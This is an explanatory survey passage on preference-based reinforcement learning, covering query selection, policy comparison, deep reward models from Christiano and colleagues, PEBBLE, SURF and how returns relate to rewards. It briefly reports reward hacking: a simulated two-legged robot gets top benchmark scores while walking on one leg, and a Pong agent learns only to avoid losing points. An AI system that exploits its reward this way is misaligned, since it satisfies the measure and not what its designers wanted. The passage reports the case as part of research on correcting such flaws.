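In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) objected that Akrour's method needs trajectories long enough to measure the share of time the robot spends in each kind of state. Their queries show two much shorter segments that start in the same state. On the bicycle task, a segment lasts 300 time steps, or a few seconds of riding.

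Wilson and colleagues assume that the teacher has a target policy in mind and prefers the segment that looks more like it. The program represents its beliefs as a probability for every possible setting θ of the policy's parameters. To see how well a candidate policy explains an answer, it runs that policy in a simulator from the same start state and measures how far its behaviour is from each segment:

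$$d(\sigma, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lVert s_t - s_t^\theta \rVert + \lVert a_t - a_t^\theta \rVert\right]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the states and actions in the segment, and those marked θ come from the candidate policy. If the candidate were the teacher's target, the chance that he prefers segment 1 would be

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(d(\sigma^2, \theta) - d(\sigma^1, \theta)\right)$$

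where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula uses the noise level from the experiments, a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose only two policies are possible, A and B, and they are equally likely. A's behaviour is at distance 1 from the first segment and 2 from the second, while B's is at distance 2 from the first and 1 from the second. The teacher has an 84% chance of picking the first segment if the policy is A, and a 16% chance if it is B. If the teacher picks the first segment, the probability of A rises from 50% to 84%.

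To combine many answers, the program multiplies these chances together and by a prior that favours small parameters. No formula gives the resulting distribution directly, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it and uses the most probable one. It can keep every answer because it can check each new candidate policy against all the old segments. Neural-network methods that fit a policy directly to preferences appeared about a decade later.

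The assumption about the teacher is restrictive because it implies that the teacher will dislike any segment that reaches the goal by a different route from the target policy, however good the segment is. The distance also adds up positions, speeds and actions, so it depends on their units. Wilson and colleagues note that other distance functions could replace this one.

They proposed two ways to choose a query. In both, the designer supplies a distribution over sensible start states, and the learner draws pairs of policies from its current beliefs.

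The simpler criterion is the expected trajectory difference. The program draws a start state and two policies, runs both several times in the simulator, and computes the average distance between their segments. If this distance exceeds a threshold, it shows the teacher one segment from each policy. Otherwise it tries another start state and pair, and after a set number of failures it uses the pair that differed most. The threshold in the experiments was about 1.64. At that distance, a teacher would recognise the target policy's segment 95% of the time if the target were one of the two policies and always behaved the same way. Wilson and colleagues call this criterion "query by disagreement", although it measures how differently two policies behave rather than comparing predictions of the teacher's answer.

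Expected belief change measures how much the answer would alter the program's beliefs. The program generates a set of candidate queries. For each one it works out the new distribution over policies after either answer, and how far that distribution is from the current one. It then weights the two results by the probability of each answer y:

$$\text{EBC} = \sum_{y} P(y) \int \left| P(\theta) - P(\theta \mid y) \right| d\theta$$

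In the example with A and B, either answer shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 84/16, a change of 0.34 for each policy and 0.68 in total. If both policies gave the first segment a 50% chance, the teacher's answer would be completely unpredictable, but the program would learn nothing from it about which policy is right, so the expected belief change would be zero. Unlike the expected utility of selection, neither of these criteria favours segments that the teacher is likely to enjoy.

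Wilson and colleagues tested both criteria on four control tasks against random queries:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Mountain car | Random selection needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Both criteria learned much faster than random selection |
| Acrobot, a two-link arm that swings up into a handstand | Random selection needed only 25 queries, so there was little to gain |
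| Riding a bicycle | Hardly any difference |

Expected belief change did slightly better than expected trajectory difference on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so Wilson and colleagues started every segment close to balance. From there, even random pairs show clearly which policy is better, which left less for the query selection method to improve.

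The tenfold saving on the mountain car probably overstates the value of choosing the question. Random selection drew its policies from the prior, ignoring all earlier answers, and many of its pairs looked nearly identical. A fairer baseline would have drawn random pairs from the current beliefs, which the other two criteria also drew from. The simulated teacher also answered according to the distance model that the learner assumed.

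### Letting policies compete

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) searched for policies without modelling the teacher. They built on CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Akrour and colleagues used on the bicycle. CMA-ES produces each new generation of policies using only the ranking of the current ones, not their exact scores, and comparisons between trajectories can supply that ranking.

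To compare two policies, the program runs each of them n times and compares every trajectory of the first with every trajectory of the second. The share of these n² comparisons that the first policy wins is an estimate of its chance of producing the better trajectory. Pairs that can't be ranked count as half a win for each side. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance lies within

$$\pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

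of the estimate. Once this range no longer includes one half, the program knows with that confidence which policy is better and can stop comparing the two.

The closer two policies are in quality, the more runs it takes to tell which is better. If the first policy wins 70% of the comparisons, 95% confidence takes 47 runs of each policy, or 2,209 comparisons. At 60%, it takes 185 runs of each and more than 34,000 comparisons. These figures are for one pair, and the algorithm needs narrower ranges because it must be right about all pairs at once. To reduce the number of runs, it stops testing a candidate once there are enough results to decide whether to keep it. In the experiments, it generated seven policies at a time, kept three, and never ran one policy more than 100 times per generation.

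Policies can also beat one another in a circle, even if the teacher ranks all trajectories consistently. For example, suppose nine trajectories are numbered from worst (1) to best (9). Policy A produces trajectories 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B produces 1, 6 and 8, and C produces 3, 5 and 7. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore rank policies by how many others they beat. They prove that, given enough runs, the program will very probably keep the smallest group of policies that beats everything outside it, or part of that group if it is too large to keep.

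A policy can also win most comparisons without having the highest return. A treatment that is slightly better for 60% of patients and fatal for the rest would beat one that keeps everyone alive, because the method counts only how often a policy wins, not how large its losses are.

The program can't reuse answers after it moves to the next generation. Each answer only adds to the win count of one pair of policies, and the next generation has new policies whose counts start at zero. Without a utility function, only the region of parameters where the search continues carries over. Busa-Fekete and colleagues recognised that this would be a lot of work for a human expert, and suggested training a model on past answers to replace some of the queries.

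They tested the method on the cancer task with the same unranked pairs as before. Each learner could simulate up to 10,000 treatments, and they evaluated its policy on 300 virtual patients, repeating the whole process 100 times. The two preference-based methods, this one and action ranking, kept more patients alive than the two reward-based methods, but only during the first 4,000 simulated treatments.

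Many patients died in this version of the task, which left many pairs unranked. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then reduced the risk of death. The preference-based methods now had the highest survival rates, but their total reward was no better than that of constant or random doses. The numerical reward evidently did not capture survival well, despite the −60 penalty for death. This illustrates the problem with hand-written rewards, although the preferences also came from a hand-written rule for comparing patients, and no doctor judged the treatments.

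### Scoring single steps without a simulator

Action ranking and Wilson's method both need a simulator that can start from any state, and *Programming by Feedback* needs a model of how the environment responds. Such a model is often unavailable for a physical robot and hard to learn, especially when states and actions are continuous. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed this requirement.

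Their method learns a utility for each step, as a weighted sum of features of the state and action. A trajectory's utility is the sum over its steps, so the teacher can still compare whole trajectories. The method draws many weight vectors that are plausible given the teacher's answers, rather than a single best one. The average of their scores estimates how good a trajectory is, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain that estimate is. Since the utility scores single steps, a reinforcement learning algorithm can use it like an ordinary reward.

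The algorithm is Relative Entropy Policy Search, which limits how much the policy may change in one update. It measures the change by relative entropy:

$$D = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

For example, if a policy chooses each of two actions half the time and the limit is 0.1, the next policy can choose the better action at most about 72% of the time, however much higher its utility is.

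The limit keeps the robot's behaviour varied for longer. If the policy immediately maximised the first rough utility function, its trajectories would soon all look alike, and the program would learn little from comparing them. Wilson's random queries had the same problem on the mountain car. With gradual updates, the policy's randomness produces varied trajectories, which are used both to improve the policy and to query the teacher.

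The query compares the best trajectory so far with the most promising new one. This resembles APRIL, but the new trajectory comes from the runs the robot has just made to improve its policy, so the program doesn't have to construct one for the question. The method may therefore miss a more informative comparison that uses a trajectory the current policy would never produce. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, defends this undirected exploration, arguing that it copes better with high-dimensional problems. He keeps all the old answers when new ones arrive, because every answer remains evidence about the same utility function.

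In his thesis, Wirth also returned to annotated chess games, which contain judgements by real people. He used the comments to learn a function that evaluates chess positions, and concluded that noise is the biggest problem with human preferences. The experiments on the other methods used simulated comparisons, so they show little about how those methods would cope with this noise.

The four approaches differ as follows:

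| Method | What it learns | What it asks | Simulator or model | Reuse of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action ranking (Fürnkranz and colleagues) | A ranking of the actions in each state | Which of two rollouts is better, when they start in the same state with different actions | Simulator that can start from any sampled state | Only until the next policy update |
| Distribution over policies (Wilson and colleagues) | A probability for each possible policy | Which of two short segments from the same start state is closer to the target behaviour | Simulator that can start from any chosen state | All answers |
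| Competing policies (Busa-Fekete and colleagues) | A policy, found by evolutionary search | Which of two trajectories is better, one from each policy | No model, but many runs of every candidate | Only within one generation |
| Step utility (*Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | A score for each step | Whether the most promising new trajectory is better than the best so far | None | All answers |

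## How was the method scaled to deep neural networks?

In 2016, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann learned step scores that were weighted sums of features. A year later, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which learns useful features from raw inputs. This let them train agents on Atari video games, where the input at each step is the last four screen images, or 28,224 numbers, compared with two numbers in Akrour's mountain car.

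The network is called the reward model and, like Wirth's utility function, scores single steps.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues split the training loop into three processes that run at the same time, because a person answers questions far more slowly than a simulator runs. The first process runs the agent and improves its policy. The second sends a person pairs of clips, favouring pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ. The third refits these models to the person's answers.

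Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps on the robot tasks and 25 on Atari. Unlike Wilson's segments, the two clips usually start in different states, so the robot may start one upright and the other on its back. People had written instructions to judge only what they saw happen in the clip.

A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred answers without learning what they have in common. To prevent this, the program trains three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their rescaled outputs. It also holds back about 37% of the answers from each network and adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

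Assuming that 10% of answers are random limits the effect of misclicks. Suppose the model scores two clips 10 points apart and the person accidentally picks the lower-scoring one. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the slope of the loss is almost 1, its maximum, so this answer affects the scores about as much as any answer can. With the 10% allowance, the slope is below 0.001, and the answer has almost no effect.

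The reward also changes every time the program refits the model, which can destabilise a reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's latest runs and so don't use an old model's rewards for long. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant spread, so on Atari they could keep the settings that worked with the real reward.

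Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons most often at the start of training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were between clips of an untrained policy. After that, the rate of comparisons fell in proportion to 2 / (2 + T), where T is the number of time steps so far in millions. It halved after 2 million steps and dropped to a quarter of its initial value after 6 million.

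### Clips instead of whole trajectories

Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's *APRIL* and *Programming by Feedback*. Besides the neural network, the main change was to show people clips instead of whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that comparing whole trajectories would take people about ten times as long per answer.

The people Christiano and colleagues hired took 3 to 5 seconds per question, so 700 answers took between 35 minutes and an hour. If questions about whole trajectories took ten times as long, 700 answers would take roughly six to ten hours. Akrour's learners needed only a few dozen answers, but their tasks were much simpler. Christiano and colleagues didn't run Akrour's method on their own tasks, so we don't know how the total human time would compare.

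Christiano and colleagues studied how long a clip should be. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so shortening a clip further saved almost no time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. They therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which the time still grew with the length.

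They also used a simulated teacher to train on single frames from the robot tasks instead of clips. With the same 700 answers, the agents did much worse and would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They compared training on human answers with training on simulated answers, and compared both with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward.

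On every robot task, agents trained with 700 answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

The results from human feedback on the robot tasks show how well people can convey a goal already written down. The instructions for Hopper, a one-legged robot, told people to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. Each human result comes from a single training run, and on two of the eight tasks one of the authors made the comparisons.

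Atari games were harder, and people gave 5,500 answers per game after playing it for five minutes. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't use it.

| Game | Compared with reinforcement learning on the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated answers matched it or came close |
| Seaquest | Simulated answers came near it eventually, but more slowly |
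| Qbert | Simulated answers came near it eventually; with human answers, the agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated answers never matched it, though the agent improved a lot |
| Enduro, a racing game | Human answers beat it |

In Breakout, the agent reached a score of about 20, or 50 with enough answers. Its failure on Qbert may be due to the short clips, which can be confusing. In Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely scores because it hardly ever overtakes another car. People also rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. On most games, about 40% fewer simulated answers were often as useful as the human ones.

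The method is meant for tasks that have no programmed reward. Christiano and colleagues used 900 answers to teach Hopper to do backflips in less than an hour, and 800 to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 answers, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave all these answers themselves. Viewers can judge the results only from videos.

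### Why the questions must continue during training

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start and then trained the agent on a fixed reward model. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

The reward model had learned only part of the real reward. An untrained Pong player mostly misses the ball, so its clips show clearly that missing is bad but probably contain few points won. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the reward model was not trained on, and nobody corrects the model's predictions there.

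Methods that learn from a fixed set of answers therefore need good behaviour in the data from the start. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, for example, takes its clips from a mixture of random, mid-level and expert runs in a 1:2:2 ratio.

### PEBBLE: reusing experience

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, they expected little benefit from reducing the number of answers much further.

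Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, thought the burden on people was still too large. They attributed this to on-policy algorithms, which discard each batch of experience soon after learning from it, so the agent needs a great deal of new experience and someone has to keep supervising it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a buffer and learns from it many times.

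Soft actor-critic trains a network to predict the return that follows each action. For every stored step, it moves the prediction towards

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where r̂ is the reward from the reward model and V is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 for lunging forward. After more answers, it learns that lunges end in falls and lowers the score to −0.3. The buffer still contains the old 0.8, so the agent would keep learning to lunge. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Abdelkareem and colleagues call the high cost of this relabelling the method's main limitation, but it costs computer time and spares the teacher's.

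PEBBLE also improves the first questions, which would otherwise show only random movement. Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the teacher answers anything. During this phase, its reward for reaching a state s is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where s^k is the k-th closest state among those already in the buffer. A state whose k-th neighbour is at a distance of 2 earns 0.69, while one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3, so the agent seeks out states unlike those it has visited. The teacher's first questions then cover a wider range of behaviour. The exploration is also useful later, because PEBBLE can relabel those steps and train on them.

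Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a simulated teacher on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. PEBBLE performed as well with 1,400 answers as soft actor-critic trained on the real reward. Their version of Christiano's method used a newer on-policy algorithm and received up to 2,100 answers, but it performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the real reward. Relabelling significantly improved PEBBLE's performance on the four-legged robot, and early exploration improved it further. Early exploration also helped Christiano's method on two of the three tasks.

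Lee and colleagues then tested PEBBLE on Meta-World, a set of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects such as drawers and windows. PEBBLE again matched training on the real reward, but it needed many more answers. The budget was 2,500 to 10,000 answers on four tasks, and 25,000 and 50,000 on the two hardest. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

The experiments with real people used far fewer answers. The researchers taught Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, compared with Christiano's 900, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also corrected a case of reward hacking, in which a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got top scores while walking on only one leg. It learned to use both with 200 answers. The researchers knew the method well and judged the behaviour by eye, so other users may need more answers.

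### SURF: letting the model answer some questions

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) tried to get more out of each human answer with *SURF*. The agent's buffer contains a practically unlimited supply of clips that nobody has compared. SURF takes pairs of these clips and uses the reward model's prediction, called a pseudo-label, as the answer.

A wrong pseudo-label would reinforce the model's mistake, so SURF keeps a pseudo-label only when the model is at least 99% confident in it, or 99.9% on some tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 99% confidence requires the scores of the two clips to differ by at least 4.6.

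SURF also makes several training examples out of one answer by cropping the clips. It cuts a stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step clip, starting at random points, and assumes the teacher would still prefer the same one. The two cropped clips must have equal length, because the model adds up each step's reward and a longer clip could score higher just by having more steps.

Cropping also makes the pseudo-labels more useful. When the model gives a label a probability of 99%, the slope of the loss is only 0.01, so training on that label barely changes the model. The slope is larger if the model gives the label a lower probability on the cropped version, and the model then learns to score both versions consistently.

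Park and colleagues added these two techniques to PEBBLE and tested them with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. On a walking task with 100 answers, each technique helped on its own, and using both worked best. The improvement was largest with only 50 or 100 answers.

On Window Open, a Meta-World task, SURF matched training on the real reward with 400 answers, while PEBBLE did much worse with the same number. Park and colleagues note that PEBBLE needed 2,500 answers in its original experiments, about six times as many. That comparison is less direct because the original PEBBLE clips on Meta-World were only 10 steps long. Its 2,500 pairs of clips total 50,000 steps, close to the 48,000 in SURF's 400 pairs. A person would probably still answer SURF's 400 questions faster than PEBBLE's 2,500, since Christiano and colleagues found that making very short clips even shorter saves hardly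 any time.

### How many answers do current methods need?

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 250 answers on four Meta-World tasks and 1,000 on two others. It chooses clips with clear movement in different directions, and encourages the agent to explore states similar to those in clips the teacher has compared. After a million time steps, its average success rate was 97% when added to a more recent method and 86% when added to PEBBLE, compared with 53% for PEBBLE alone.

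The three methods compare as follows on Window Open, always with a simulated teacher:

| Method | Answers | Steps per clip | Total steps in all clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (Lee and colleagues) | 2,500 | 10 | 50,000 | Matched training on the real reward |
| SURF (Park and colleagues) | 400 | 60 | 48,000 | Matched training on the real reward |
| SENIOR (Ni and colleagues) | 250 | 50 | 25,000 | 90% success |

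The number of answers fell by a factor of ten between 2021 and 2025, but the amount of behaviour they covered only halved.

*PB$^2$* (2025) uses even fewer answers, between 4 and 20, but for simple navigation tasks. Its simulated teacher answers at random when two trajectories are nearly equal.

These low numbers may not hold for real people. Ni and colleagues' simulated teacher made no mistakes in the main experiments. When they made 10% of its answers wrong on two tasks, their query selection method did much worse. They also tested whether the trained policies work outside the simulator, using a physical robot arm, and the success rate ranged from 60% for closing a box to 100% for closing a door. This test didn't involve human answers.

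Several recent papers use human answers, though often for policies trained on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *PrefMoE* (2026) reuses crowdsourced answers from earlier research. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does the same for walking robots, and adds new answers on Meta-World from four people outside robotics. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people for ratings instead of comparisons. The participants' ratings varied a lot, but the new method learned more from them than White's earlier rating method did.

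The number of answers people give to teach a new behaviour during training has not clearly fallen. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, an average of one every two seconds. This was possible because it compared groups of clips, so one decision produced several preferences. Teaching a two-legged robot to do the splits took fewer preferences (616) but more time (40 minutes), so the number of preferences is a poor guide to how long a person has to work.

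Even when real people answer, the experimenters may influence them. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips on a screen that also showed each clip's total real reward, as a guide for close cases. In some comparisons, most still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that earns a high reward can look clumsy or indirect.

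## What is the difference between learning a return and learning a reward?

Akrour's first two methods gave each trajectory one score, while Christiano's reward model scores every step and adds up the scores. Either kind of score can predict which of two trajectories the teacher will prefer, and for some ways of describing a trajectory they are the same. Where they differ, the choice affects which preferences the program can represent, which algorithms can train the policy, and whether the result remains useful when the environment changes.

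### Three kinds of utility

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility function. A return-based utility gives a complete trajectory a single score. A reward-based utility scores each step, regardless of what happens later, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. A value-based utility scores a state by how well the agent can expect to do from there if it acts optimally.

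Suppose a robot in a corridor has to reach its charger quickly, so it gets a reward of −1 for every step. A four-step run then has a return of −4. The square three steps from the charger has a value of −3, because that is the best return the robot can get from there. The reward is the same on every square, while the value rises as the robot gets closer to the charger.

In value-based methods, the teacher judges which of two states is better and so has to foresee what would follow from each. Wirth learned a value function from annotated chess games. A commentator who says that White is better has already thought about how the game might continue.

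| | Return-based | Reward-based | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A whole trajectory | A single step | A state, including its prospects |
| What the teacher usually compares | Trajectories | Trajectories or segments | States |
| Who works out which steps mattered | Nobody | The program | The teacher |
| How the program finds a policy | Search over complete policies | Reinforcement learning, or search over complete policies | Picks the action that leads to the best next state |

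To pick the action that leads to the best next state, a program must be able to determine where each action leads. The rules of chess provide this information, but a walking robot usually has no such rules.

### When a return is a sum of rewards

Suppose the program describes each step by a list of features φ(s, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩. The return of a trajectory is then

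$$\sum_t \gamma^t \langle w, \phi(s_t, a_t) \rangle = \Big\langle w, \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t) \Big\rangle$$

On the right side of the equation, the same weights apply to the features of the whole trajectory, each of which is the discounted total of a step feature. A program that fits a weighted sum to these totals therefore also learns a reward for single steps, even if it only compared whole trajectories. Akrour and colleagues used this equation in 2012 to relate their method to inverse reinforcement learning, where the learned reward also defines a score for trajectories.

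For example, suppose the features are the distance a robot moves forward in metres, with a weight of 10, and whether it touches a wall, with a weight of −3, and there is no discounting. In three steps, the robot moves 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 metres and touches a wall on the last step. The totals are 1.2 metres and one contact, so the score is 12 − 3 = 9. Scoring the steps separately gives 5, 5 and −1, which also add up to 9.

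Learning a reward requires the return to be a sum of step scores, but each score can be arbitrarily complex. Christiano's, for example, is the output of a neural network. Some judgements cannot be expressed as a sum over steps. If a teacher judges a walk by its worst stumble, no sum of step scores can reproduce that return in general.

Discounting causes a smaller mismatch. According to Wirth and colleagues, the methods in their survey do not discount when they score trajectories for comparison, because the teacher shouldn't have to consider discounting. (The pole-balancing task in *Programming by Feedback* is an exception.) The algorithm that trains the policy usually does discount, so it maximises a slightly different quantity from the one the program fitted to the teacher's answers.

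### When they differ

APRIL described a trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. If a trajectory has T steps, of which n_k fall in cluster k, its score is

$$U = \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t w_{c(t)}$$

where c(t) is the cluster the robot is in at time t. This is the average of the step scores. If all trajectories have the same length, the average and the sum rank them identically. If the lengths vary, they may not.

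A run of 100 steps and a run of 200 steps can each spend 60% of the time in open space and 40% near a wall. Both then have the description (0.6, 0.4), so they get the same score whatever the weights are. If every step has a reward of −1, however, their returns are −100 and −200. A teacher who wants the robot to finish quickly would prefer the shorter run, and no weights on the time shares can express that preference.

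The mountain car raises this problem, because the teacher preferred the run that reached the top sooner. A run stops at the top, so the top never appears in its description. Akrour and colleagues point out that the right reward would therefore be negative on every other cluster, and suggest that this is one reason inverse reinforcement learning needed seven iterations on this task. When runs are described by time shares, a weight of −1 on every cluster gives every run a score of −1, because the shares add up to 1. APRIL still learned the task after about 15 comparisons, so the shares must have contained other useful information. For example, a fast run probably spends more of its time at high speed.

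A footnote in *APRIL* mentions the alternative of using the discounted total time in each cluster, which would have made the score a sum of rewards. Akrour and colleagues chose shares of time for simplicity.

Averaging the step scores is sometimes closer to what the teacher means than summing them. Someone who judges how smoothly a robot walks presumably doesn't find a walk twice as smooth because it lasted twice as long, but a sum of positive step scores would double if the robot kept walking equally well.

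### Why Akrour's methods fall into different classes

Wirth and colleagues list APRIL under return-based utilities and *Programming by Feedback* under reward-based ones, although both methods fit a weighted sum to comparisons of whole demonstrations.

The pole-balancing task shows the difference. Akrour and colleagues described the pole by nine bell-shaped functions of its angle and angular speed, each highest at a particular combination of the two. A demonstration's features were the discounted totals of these functions. By the equation above, the learned weights also define a reward for each step, which Akrour and colleagues gave to least-squares policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. APRIL's evolutionary search did not need this reward because it only needed a score for each policy.

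However, some methods are hard to classify. The survey lists the 2011 method under both headings, although that method also used time shares. In *Programming by Feedback*, the bicycle policy came from a search over complete policies that didn't use step scores. Looking back on the field in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) groups his 2014 method with Christiano's, as methods that go from preferences to rewards and then to reinforcement learning. It is more accurate to classify each experiment by whether its trajectory features add up over steps and whether the optimiser uses that fact.

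### Which steps deserve the credit?

A return-based method can leave the temporal credit assignment problem unsolved because it doesn't have to identify which steps made a trajectory good, whereas a reward-based method has to divide each judgement among the steps.

With the Bradley–Terry model, the program does this as it fits the scores. Let P be the probability it gave to the teacher's actual choice. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of a step is

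$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t} = \begin{cases} -(1 - P) & \text{for every step in the preferred segment} \\ +(1 - P) & \text{for every step in the other segment} \end{cases}$$

One answer therefore raises the scores of all steps in the preferred segment equally and lowers the scores of all steps in the other. The program can separate good steps from bad ones only because the same kinds of step occur in different proportions in different segments.

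Suppose a person prefers a clip with two strides and one stumble to a clip with one stride and two stumbles, and the model gives all strides one score and all stumbles another. Each stride or stumble in the preferred clip pushes its score up, and each one in the other clip pushes its score down, so the stride score rises overall and the stumble score falls.

This can also give credit to the wrong behaviour. If the robot swings an arm whenever it takes a stride, the same answers also raise the score of arm-swinging. A policy that stands still and swings its arm might then get a high score. More clips of the same kind won't separate the two behaviours, so the teacher would have to see clips in which one occurs without the other.

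Starting states cause a similar problem. If two trajectories start in different states, the teacher may prefer one because it had a better start. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with this in practice. Christiano's clips usually start in different states. Scoring each step can account for some of the difference, because a robot lying on its back can get a low score in either clip. This works only if the teacher's judgement of a clip is close to the sum of its step scores.

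Wirth and Fürnkranz tried another way of assigning credit in 2013, as the survey describes. When two trajectories passed through the same state, their program estimated the probability that the action chosen there was responsible for the teacher's preference. A later version assumed that every step contributed equally to the result. This version needed fewer preferences, but its assumption is false for many tasks.

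### Which algorithms can train the policy?

Black-box search methods such as CMA-ES need only a return. Wirth and colleagues attribute this approach's good results to its simplicity, but it needs many runs because it ignores what happens within each one. They say it typically suits policies with fewer than a hundred parameters, though APRIL trained a network with 397.

Step scores also allow the use of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from individual steps. If a robot walks well for 50 steps and then falls, the algorithm can learn from the good steps and the fall separately. This can require much less experience, but errors in the predicted returns can make training unstable.

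A program that has learned a reward for each step can add the rewards up to get a return and optimise that with black-box search. Going from a return to rewards is harder, because a total of 9 over three steps can be divided in infinitely many ways. The program could assign the whole return to the last step, but the agent would then get only one number per run, and the last state often doesn't show how the agent got there.

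Reinforcement learning can fail even when it has a reward, as it did on the bicycle task in preliminary experiments for *Programming by Feedback*. Akrour and colleagues suggest that it failed because least-squares policy iteration fits its predicted returns by minimising the average squared error, while the quality of the policy depends on the largest error. For example, if the prediction is too high by 10 in one state out of 10,000 and exact everywhere else, the mean squared error is only 0.01, but the agent may go straight to that state.

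Return-based methods can also be useful when the robot should be run as little as possible. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues describe a robot arm that Kupcsik and colleagues trained in 2015 to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. The learned utility was a function of the person's situation and the policy's parameters, so the program could score a new policy without trying it on the robot. Averaged over five trials, performance improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues write that it is unclear how many preferences this took, and that the approach probably wouldn't scale to policies with many parameters.

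None of these results compares learning a return with learning a reward with everything else the same. Akrour says that current methods with deep networks need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that generated their queries actively. But the newer methods also had harder tasks, learned their own features and chose their queries differently, so the gap doesn't show that returns are easier to learn than rewards.

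### Does a reward carry over to a new environment?

According to Wirth and colleagues, a reward-based utility transfers easily to other domains, while a value-based one does not. Suppose a blocked corridor leaves a square seven steps from the charger instead of three. The square's value falls from −3 to −7, but the reward is still −1 per step, so a robot that has learned the reward only needs to find a new route. The claim about transfer follows from the definitions, and the survey includes no experiment to support it.

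Whether a learned return still applies to a different robot depends on what the program scores. Weights on the share of time spent at each sensor reading describe which readings the teacher likes, and these could remain valid on a heavier robot with the same sensors. Kupcsik's utility scores the policy's parameters. On a heavier arm, the same parameters would produce a different movement, so the old scores might no longer apply.

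Learned rewards can also depend on the environment more than the definition suggests. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. If so, the model was partly a value function, and it could wrongly reward the same behaviour in an environment where that behaviour has different results.

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately build knowledge of the environment into the reward model. They suspect that people judge outcomes more than isolated states and actions. Their reward model first compresses the state and action into a short internal description. The program trains this description on two tasks at once:

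1. It predicts a compressed version of the next state, using every step the agent has taken.
2. It predicts the teacher's answers, using a simple weighted sum of the description as the reward.

The first task needs no answers from the teacher, so the program learns from far more data than the clips the teacher compared. Metcalf and colleagues added this task to PEBBLE and tested two versions with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, averaging over ten runs. With 50 answers, the policy for a two-legged walking robot reached 66% of the performance of one trained on the real reward, against 21% for PEBBLE alone. On a four-legged robot, the figures were 83% and 38%.

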